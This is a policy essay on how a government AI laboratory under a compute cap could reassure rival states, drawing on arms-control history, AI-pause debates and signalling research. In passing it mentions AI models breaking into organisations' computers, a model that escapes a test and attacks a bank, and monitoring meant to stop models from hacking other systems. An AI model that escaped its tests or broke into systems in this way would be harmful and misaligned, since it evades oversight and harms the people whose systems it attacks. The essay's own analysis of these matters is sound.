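A treaty gives the rival more time than a small cluster does only if the host respects the notice period. A cautious rival will look mainly at the right-hand column, which depends only on the number of chips. Even the 164-day figure is too high if the host has spare accelerators in a warehouse.

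Legal commitments are still useful because they make a quiet exit harder. A president can cancel an order in a classified memo, but repealing a statute takes a public vote, and breaking a treaty requires officials to act against a published text, which someone may object to or resign over. The law should therefore not let the head of government waive the cap on national security grounds, because the host could then leave as quickly and quietly as if it had only made a pledge.

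None of these arrangements slows the transfer of an existing model to the armed forces, however long the notice period.

### What became of earlier promises

The United States briefly had a rule that resembled part of a compute cap. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the regulations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

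A foreign government would have learned little from the federal order anyway. Companies reported to Washington, not to the public, and the example laboratory would have stayed below both reporting thresholds, at half the limit for computation per training run and a fifth of the limit for speed. But the revocation shows that a rival that has to plan beyond the next election can't rely much on an executive order. California's SB 53, which sets the same threshold for training runs, is a statute and has outlasted the federal order.

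The Open Skies Treaty was much stronger, but the United States and Russia both left it. From 2002, members could photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, and they made more than 1,500 such flights. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. It gave notice in May 2020 and left in November, as the treaty allowed. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they wouldn't pass their photographs to Washington. Their answers did not satisfy Russia, which gave notice in June 2021 and left on 18 December, ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

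Both countries gave the required six months' notice, but nobody used the time to save the treaty. The American withdrawal shows that a statute can fail to restrain a president. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal. The administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. In 2021 the US Air Force retired the two aircraft it had used for the flights, which made a return more expensive. A host that dismantled its inspection equipment would likewise make its own return harder.

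Inspections under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended long before its limits did. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, and that November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission in Cairo. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, so Russia escaped the checks without giving notice. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

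Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, but American officials could no longer confirm that it did. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two countries made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a new and modernised treaty. Within a week Russia's foreign minister said that his country would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, but neither side now had the right to check this, as inspectors had under the treaty.

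A laboratory agreement can close this gap by stating that suspension counts as withdrawal, that inspections continue throughout the notice period, and that a host which refuses two visits in a row has given notice, whatever it calls its decision. These clauses would give the rival a date from which to count its 164 days, though they would not force a host to admit anyone.

### The first step in 1991

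Agreements take a long time to negotiate, so a host may prefer to limit its laboratory first and invite the rival to follow. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, signed in July 1991, took nine years. The best-known precedent for acting first is the presidential nuclear initiatives. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. President Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later.

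Neither leader was sacrificing much, because the Cold War was ending and many of the weapons had lost their purpose. A failed coup in Moscow that August had also raised fears that some of them might fall into the wrong hands. Bush wanted the Soviet Union to gather up its scattered warheads, and moving first was a quick way to encourage that.

Both countries did much of what they had promised. By May 1992 the tactical warheads stationed in the other Soviet republics were in Russia, and in July Bush announced that the United States had finished withdrawing its own ground-launched and naval weapons from deployment. The United States destroyed the artillery shells over the following decade. In January 1992 President Yeltsin had extended Russia's promises to include destroying a third of its naval tactical warheads and half of those for anti-aircraft missiles. But American officials have since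 said that Russia did not fully keep its word, especially about warheads for its ground forces.

No one outside Russia can settle the matter, because the initiatives included no inspections and Moscow never published how many warheads it had at the start. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 run from about 12,000 to more than 20,000 warheads, so outsiders cannot check a cut stated as "a third" of it. The initiatives were also easy to reverse, and the United States is now developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines.

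A laboratory could avoid the worst of this by publishing its inventory before it promises any cuts, and then cutting in small steps. The host might disconnect the racks that hold 5,000 of its 20,000 accelerators and seal them for six months, show the seals to foreign observers, and ask the rival to limit a laboratory of its own. A run at the cap would then take 96 days instead of 72. If the rival responded, the host could seal another 5,000, and the run would take 145 days. If it didn't, the host could break the seals, having lost some research time but no equipment.

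### The voluntary limits of 2026

AI companies have had a similar argument about moving first. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported Anthropic's view that a developer pausing alone would mostly give the lead to those that continued. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it.

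In November, Anthropic took two limited steps on its own, which its chief executive, Amodei, announced in the essay in which he also proposed legislation. The company postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the announcement, which describes the wait as a "first small step" adopted "as an experiment". Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

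AI models now help to build their successors, so each improvement in their research ability speeds up the next. A wait between training a model and using it for this work slows the cycle. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days and explain that research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the same forecasting model, so the two results do not confirm each other.

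Lifland estimates that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, probably a slight underestimate, though it sounds like a bigger concession than the wait. Other research continues in the meantime, and Amodei expects smaller-scale work to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A state that postponed one large run at its laboratory while the experiments continued would have the same trouble convincing a rival that it had slowed down.

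It is unclear whether either step was a costly signal. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, perhaps for other reasons, but investors evidently did not see a ruinous sacrifice. Häggström thinks the steps are far too small, and that a company which might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland would also like a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, but wants the United States to resume, as slowly as it safely can, if China proves determined to race.

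A foreign government can check almost none of this. To verify the 14-day wait, it would have to know when training ended, whether the model counts as an advance on the frontier, and what each researcher used it for. The company's power use won't reveal the delayed run if the chips are busy with other work. The staff changes are a little easier to trace. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety and security work, and some of them will probably update their public profiles. METR's six evaluators inside the company could look at the records. In his September essay, Amodei admitted that in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

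A state laboratory could make a waiting period easier to check by recording in its training register the day it saved the final weights and the day anyone first used the model for further research. Inspectors could compare both dates with the job log.

Getting competitors to reciprocate has been difficult even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Six American companies reached an agreement only at the White House, and it doesn't limit any of them.

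### A "morally binding" accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies should monitor what their models can do during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

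The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets this as leaving room for a tougher federal regime. The signatories immediately disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei described it as only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

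Outsiders can read the accord and see who signed it. They can also check whether a company has named an auditor and a board committee, if it publishes the names. But the auditors report to the board, so a rival would not see their findings. A rival also would not learn how much computing power anyone uses, because the accord sets no numerical limit. The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models and does not mention government laboratories.

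Its four layers could still serve as a domestic model. A national lab with an internal checking team, an outside auditor and an independent board would find it harder to drop a cap quietly. To reassure a foreign state, the host would also have to share the auditor's report with that state and legally require the board to disclose any breach.

### A procedure for doubts

Even a host that fully intends to keep its limit will produce puzzling evidence. The visit described earlier followed nine days of power use that looked like training but turned out to be consistent with a network test. Without a procedure, the rival might have gone straight to the newspapers, and the host might have refused out of pride to discuss it.

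The two governments could agree on these steps in advance:

| Day | Step | If the host does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rival sends a written question about a specific record | |
| 2 | The host answers in writing | The meeting goes ahead without an answer |
| 5 | Officials and engineers from both sides meet under a neutral chair | The chair records the host's absence |
| 6 to 8 | Inspectors make an extra visit, on top of the usual six a year | The chair records the refusal |
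| 18 | The chair publishes a finding | The chair publishes one from the evidence available |

The laboratory could use a quarter of its cap in those 18 days with 20,000 accelerators, or about 6% with 5,000. The host should therefore start no run above 10^24 FLOP while a question is open, and should lose part of any deposit it has made if it misses two deadlines. To stop the rival from using questions to delay research, the agreement could limit it to four a year and require each to cite a reading, a document or a named witness whom the chair can interview privately.

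The chair should be able to publish a finding without anyone's consent. If publication required a vote, the host or a friend of the host could block it. The chair should state whether the evidence fits the host's explanation and what the host refused to show, but should not guess at motives, because governments will soon stop attending if the chair accuses one of them of lying.

### The meeting Russia missed

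European states had a procedure much like this one in early 2022. Under the Vienna Document, a state worried about another state's unusual troop movements may ask for an explanation, and the other state must answer within 48 hours. If the first state is not satisfied, it may call a meeting with the other state or with all the participating states.

Ukraine put its question to Russia on 11 February 2022, as Russian forces gathered near its borders and in Crimea. On 13 February Ukraine's foreign minister announced that Russia had not answered, and he asked for a meeting within 48 hours. Russia did not attend that meeting or a wider one on 18 February, where the American ambassador estimated that between 169,000 and 190,000 Russian personnel were in and near Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February.

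A procedure cannot stop a government that has already decided to act, and Ukraine learned little from this one that satellites had not already shown. But the refusal created a dated record that Russia would not explain itself, and other governments then had less excuse to believe that the troops were on an exercise.

For the example laboratory, a refusal would be more informative, because satellites cannot detect a training run. It would also give more warning. If the host ignored a question on the second day, the rival would still have about 70 days before breakout with 20,000 accelerators, provided the run had only just begun. The rival should decide beforehand how to use this time. Ukraine's partners had no agreed response to a missed deadline under the Vienna Document, so Russia faced no additional penalty for missing it.

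The case is also a reason to keep the procedure between two governments at first. A host that objects to appearing before dozens of states may agree to meet one of them in private. If the host doesn't attend, the wider meeting can follow.

### What Washington and Beijing have written down

The United States and China have the beginnings of a channel that might be used to raise such questions. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Expectations were low. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* said recent contacts between the two governments had produced little but frustration, although AI models had broken into other organisations'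 computers over the summer, which gave both governments a reason to talk.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own account. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is the American one, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

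| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two countries agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two texts differ only in the name and, slightly, in timing. Neither defines an incident, names the offices at each end of the channel or sets a deadline for an answer. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them.

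The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month, and much of what is known about the result comes from officials' later remarks. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI always under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A rival's diplomat could quote the September texts back to the other side, but the military promise would be much harder to invoke because either government could deny having made it.

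The incident channel is poorly suited to questions about a state laboratory. It deals with things that have gone wrong, such as a model that escapes from a test and attacks a bank, but an unexplained training run may have gone exactly as the host intended. Officials could add "unexplained large runs at government laboratories" to the list of subjects without renegotiating the whole arrangement, but the host would then be taking on a duty to explain itself, which is a bigger commitment than answering calls. Lim and Kok also recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the new system does not require the two countries to trust each other first. It needs designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, so that each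 side can establish the facts before it misjudges the other.

The dialogue could carry such questions more naturally, because "risks" is broad enough to include a rival's laboratory, but it is too slow for urgent ones. Two months passed between the September summit and the November talks, and the example laboratory can nearly complete a run at its cap in that time. The governments could agree on the procedure in the dialogue and send the questions through the incident channel. Lim and Kok count the absence of private companies from the channel as a weakness, but this matters less for a state laboratory because the government that answers the question also owns the machines.

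Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks come closer to a laboratory's compute cap than anything in the American and Chinese texts. For now the compact is only a list of subjects, and the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, might agree to them without accepting any duty to admit inspectors.

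Britain could test its own proposal by publishing its AI Security Institute's computing use and answering foreign questions about it within 48 hours. This would reveal few secrets because the institute mainly evaluates other developers' models. It would also give the other G20 governments a working procedure to copy or publicly refuse.

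## Whether such measures have changed rivals' minds

Caps, registers, visits and shared control all rest on the assumption that rivals will be less afraid if they can see more. Political scientists have tested parts of that assumption in experiments, and arms control scholars have disputed it for decades.

### How people read a costly signal

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) questioned the assumption in most signalling theory that a gesture is as convincing as the sacrifice it requires, whoever is watching. They ran two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most. Suspicious respondents tended to dismiss the same evidence, so signals that required a sacrifice pushed opinions further apart.

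Some of this stubbornness is rational. Suppose an official in the rival state thinks it 90% likely that the host is hostile. The host then limits its laboratory to 5,000 accelerators, which the official believes a restrained host would do 80% of the time and a hostile one 40%. The official should now put the probability of hostility at

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 82%

A colleague who started at 50% would drop to 33% on the same evidence. The first official's reasoning becomes biased if he decides that a hostile host would probably have bought the smaller cluster too, as a trick. If he raises the probability of that from 40% to 75%, his estimate that the host is hostile hardly moves, to 89%. He would need four independent signals like this one to think the host more likely restrained than hostile if he kept the 40% figure, but 35 if he used 75%.

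Officials also judge foreign governments in groups, which may make their views even harder to change. In a large experiment by Kertzer and other co-authors, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and then revised their views less when new information arrived. The researchers concluded that in small groups first impressions may matter more than any later signal, costly or not. Resolve is not the same as hostility, but the finding suggests that a host should announce its cap on the day it founds the laboratory, because a cap that followed two years of foreign complaints would reach officials who had already written their assessments.

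Quek tested how much the size of the cost matters. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each person then saw one of the four kinds of costly signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". Finally, they rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

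| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs and tied hands, a large cost clearly raised credibility, but a small one was no better than none. With instalments, the difference between no cost and a large one could easily be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs, and he points out that a state may simply stop paying, so a promise to pay in instalments may need its own penalty. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the small and the large level. But they started from the lowest rating and, at a cost of 2, still scored slightly below tied hands, so the experiment does not show that a small deposit beats a public promise.

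Quek's respondents were ordinary Americans reading about threats between unnamed countries. He cites an earlier study in which political elites responded to costly signals much as the public did, so the choice of respondents may be less of a problem than the focus on threats rather than reassurances. More than half of the respondents believed a threat made without any costly signal. But a cautious person believes threats and doubts reassurances, and a rival's officials have a duty to be cautious, so a host should expect its reassurances to score lower than these threats did.

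The weak effect of small costs is probably the most useful result for a host. Quek links it to Fearon's older conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Similarly, a host that sealed 500 of its 20,000 accelerators might only draw attention to the other 19,500.

These studies give little reason to expect that the host can win over officials already convinced it is hostile. The host can instead try to persuade their undecided colleagues and choose measures that help even if nobody's opinion changes. For example, an official who considers the host a liar can still see that a cluster of 5,000 accelerators gives 164 days of warning.

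### Whether the measures or the goodwill came first

Supporters of confidence-building measures argue that routine contact lowers tension. In their view, officers who receive a calendar of military exercises every year stop treating each exercise as a possible invasion, and a government that has answered several harmless questions finds it easier to answer the next one. Sceptics reply that governments agree to such measures once they have decided to get along, and drop them when relations turn bad. Marie-France Desjardins emphasised the sceptical case in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) and warned against overselling the process.

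The timing of past measures favours the sceptics, who think such measures result from better relations. European states agreed the Stockholm rules in Gorbachev's second year in power. The joint nuclear measurements of 1988 came after relations between the superpowers had greatly improved, and Argentina and Brazil became friendlier before they founded their inspection agency. When Russia prepared to invade Ukraine, it ignored the procedure under which it was supposed to explain its troop movements. But the timing doesn't settle the argument, because a measure can result from better relations and then improve them further.

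Statistical studies try to separate the effect of such measures from the circumstances in which they were adopted by comparing cases that were about equally promising to begin with. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna examined how long peace lasted after wars between states. She controlled for other influences on peace, such as how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was. Peace still lasted longer under stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it held. The joint commissions resemble the example laboratory's procedure for handling doubts. That is encouraging, but the governments Fortna studied had just fought a war and knew how destructive another would be.

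Countries that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty may not be the reason they later show restraint. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu allowed for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their study is good evidence that a treaty can affect what its members do, but it did not measure whether the members' neighbours felt safer.

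India and Pakistan fit neither side's account. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the nuclear sites they promise not to attack. They did so even in 2002, while their armies were mobilising along the border, but the exchanges did not prevent the fighting of 1999 or 2025.

On this evidence, confidence-building measures can probably help two governments that would both rather avoid a conflict, but there is little sign that they change the mind of a government that wants one. A host should therefore set them up while relations are tolerable, and should prefer measures that continue unless someone stops them, such as a meter that transmits every day, over measures that need a new decision each time. The Indian and Pakistani lists may have survived partly because sending them is a fixed annual routine.

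### China's view of transparency

China has never published the total number of its nuclear warheads, and its diplomats have long resisted the idea that every state should be equally open. At nuclear treaty meetings they argue that transparency has to take account of each country's security situation, and that openness about policies and intentions matters more than openness about numbers. A country with a small arsenal also has a military reason for secrecy, because it needs some of its warheads to survive a first strike. If it published how many it had and where they were, a stronger enemy would know what to destroy.

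By the same reasoning, visits between two AI laboratories would look one-sided to both governments. Washington may fear that visitors would learn its training methods, while Beijing may fear revealing the location of its power supply to a stronger enemy. A government that believes it is stronger could respond by publishing its own figures first, without demanding the same in return.

China's best-known statement of intent is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, made on the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964. Outsiders can't check a promise about a decision that nobody has yet had to make. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that he could "drive a truck through" the policy. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military have judged that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatened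 its nuclear forces or a conventional defeat threatened the state's survival.

Other American analysts have taken China's no-first-use pledge more seriously. Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel wrote in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that China was unlikely to abandon it. At the time, China had a small arsenal and generally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, as a country that expected to strike second might. American estimates of the stockpile then rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. China kept the wording of the pledge, but the larger arsenal was weaker evidence that it would strike only second.

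A host that promises never to give its models to the armed forces asks rivals for the same kind of trust. American officials who dismiss the Chinese pledge can hardly expect Beijing to accept an American one on similar evidence. The host can make its promise more believable by giving the laboratory civilian staff, a separate site and no more chips than the research needs.

Chinese statements about transparency in AI have mostly concerned models and companies. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, called for more transparent and explainable AI. In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued that open-source development gives people a better chance of finding problems, and that the secrecy of the big technology companies makes people nervous. China's account of the November 2026 Shenzhen summit, which mentions keeping AI always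 under human control, is also a statement of intentions. Chinese researchers helped write the Safe AI Forum's paper on verification that same month, so some specialists in China are willing to discuss measurement as well. None of these texts commits the government to opening up any laboratory of its own.

### When openness shows a frightening lead

A state may reveal a military capability to impress an adversary rather than reassure it. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* studies this choice for clandestine capabilities, which are military advantages that depend on secrecy. A capability can't impress an adversary that doesn't know about it, but an adversary that learns of it may find a countermeasure. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet retaliation device deters nobody because Moscow has not yet announced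 it. *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that states in long peacetime competitions are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

Their two conditions suggest what an aggressive host would show and hide. It might display a huge cluster, because knowing about the chips would not help the rival neutralise them. It would hide a model that could break into the rival's power grid through unknown software flaws, because a rival that knew about it would fix the flaws. A host that discloses its hardware but not its models' abilities is therefore behaving much as an aggressive one would.

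The opposite behaviour would be a signal that requires the host to give something up. For example, the model in the sample register entry, which turned out to be unexpectedly good at finding security flaws, might discover some in software that the rival's power companies use. If the host sent the rival the details, it would lose a possible weapon, and the rival could test the software to confirm that the flaws were real. The host could still keep the most valuable flaws secret, so a single disclosure would prove little, but regular disclosures over several years would be more persuasive.

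Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated another danger of revealing capabilities, which is that the technology will spread. This danger applies strongly to AI, because a rival that learns an ability is achievable knows its own researchers are not wasting their time pursuing it.

Governments also time their disclosures. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines cases including the F-117 stealth aircraft, which flew in secret for years before the US Air Force acknowledged it in 1988. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three uses for such disclosures in a crisis: replacing military action, reducing the risks of brinkmanship, and compensating for battlefield weakness. A laboratory that announced an impressive model during a dispute over Taiwan could seem to be making a threat, even if its scientists had simply finished their work. Fixed publication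 dates, like those in the training register, would make that reading less likely.

The missile gap shows that the truth about a lead can calm one side and alarm the other. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. That October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. His statement gave Americans reason to relax, but it also exposed Khrushchev's bluff to the world, and some historians count this among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

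Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares current American fears with the missile gap. He argues that people who expect China to win the AI race if the United States slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. If he is right, better information about Chinese AI would reassure Washington, though learning more about American AI might worry Beijing.

The training register, which lets a rival check whether the laboratory is obeying a limit, could reveal the laboratory's lead in a less obvious way. The sample entry reports a training run of 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the model's test results. If the rival's own developers would need 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to match those results, the rival learns that the laboratory's methods are three times as efficient as theirs. That is a lead of one year if efficiency triples every year, or about six months if it rises tenfold a year.

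The host could publish test results only in broad bands, though this would look evasive. It could also require the laboratory to use only published training methods. The register would then show no secret lead in efficiency, and visiting inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal. Some experiments would take more computation, and the laboratory would lag behind companies that keep their best methods secret, but it could still study how models learn to deceive.

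### How far nuclear experience applies

Most of the evidence about reassurance comes from nuclear arms control, as do many proposals for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain. The comparison also has a growing number of critics. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, calls it conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

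Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the main differences between nuclear material and computing power in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and physics determines roughly how much of either is enough. Inspectors can therefore account for a country's material and know how large a shortfall would be worrying. Nobody can specify an equivalent amount of computing power, because data, training methods and model design also matter. States have also monopolised the material in weapons programmes, whereas private firms design, make and distribute most AI chips.

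The problem is worse for AI models because they can be copied. A laboratory that hands over a model's weights still has them, and the recipient can make as many copies as it likes, whereas a country that hands over a warhead can replace it only by using material that inspectors can track.

AI also changes much faster than states can negotiate treaties. The START negotiations took nine years, and the missiles they covered were still recognisable at the end. The computation used to train frontier models has been growing fivefold a year, so a limit that took as long to negotiate would be obsolete before anyone signed it.

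The third difference is the value of being ahead. Once each superpower could destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, extra warheads added little, and both could accept equal ceilings. If AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, a small lead might instead grow. Two laboratories under the same cap would then be unequal, and the one with slightly worse methods would have reason to break the agreement early. How much a lead is worth remains disputed. Panda raises the possibility that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did, without a moment like Hiroshima. A rival that expected this could tolerate being a year behind and would fear a single foreign laboratory much less.

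Defenders of the comparison can concede all this and still borrow the inspection methods, because a seal on a server rack works like a seal on a missile canister whatever strategy the two governments follow. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) accept that the analogy is troubled but think verification is one area where it offers useful guidance. They complain that AI specialists confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian programmes within a country, aiming to detect quickly if anyone diverts a significant quantity of material to weapons. Arms control verification checks whether states are keeping to limits they have agreed with each other.

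An agreement about a national laboratory would need to verify both a compute cap and a promise to keep models away from the armed forces. The cap resembles an arms control limit, and methods such as counting, sealing and short-notice visits carry over to it fairly well, since accelerators are physical objects that take months to buy and install. Verifying the promise is more like the International Atomic Energy Agency's task of detecting diverted nuclear material. The Agency's methods carry over badly, because the equivalent of a "significant quantity" of material is a single copy of the weights, which could be diverted in minutes.

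Panda and McKeon also warn against planning only for the worst case. A rival that demands protection against every imaginable form of cheating will reject any agreement, and will then face a laboratory with no limits. They advise specialists to prepare the technical work even while a political opening seems unlikely. But they think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and they expect the same for AI.

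More than 60 specialists at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 doubted that anyone could create an AI equivalent of the whole nuclear non-proliferation system. Several saw more promise in small areas of agreement, voluntary commitments and regular talks between experts. The Federation recommended building confidence step by step instead of waiting for one comprehensive institution. A cap on a single laboratory is about the right scale for one such step.

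LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Before a government can promise a foreign state anything about private companies, it has to pass laws that powerful firms oppose. But it owns its national laboratory, so it can limit the chips, publish the register and appoint an outside auditor before any talks begin.
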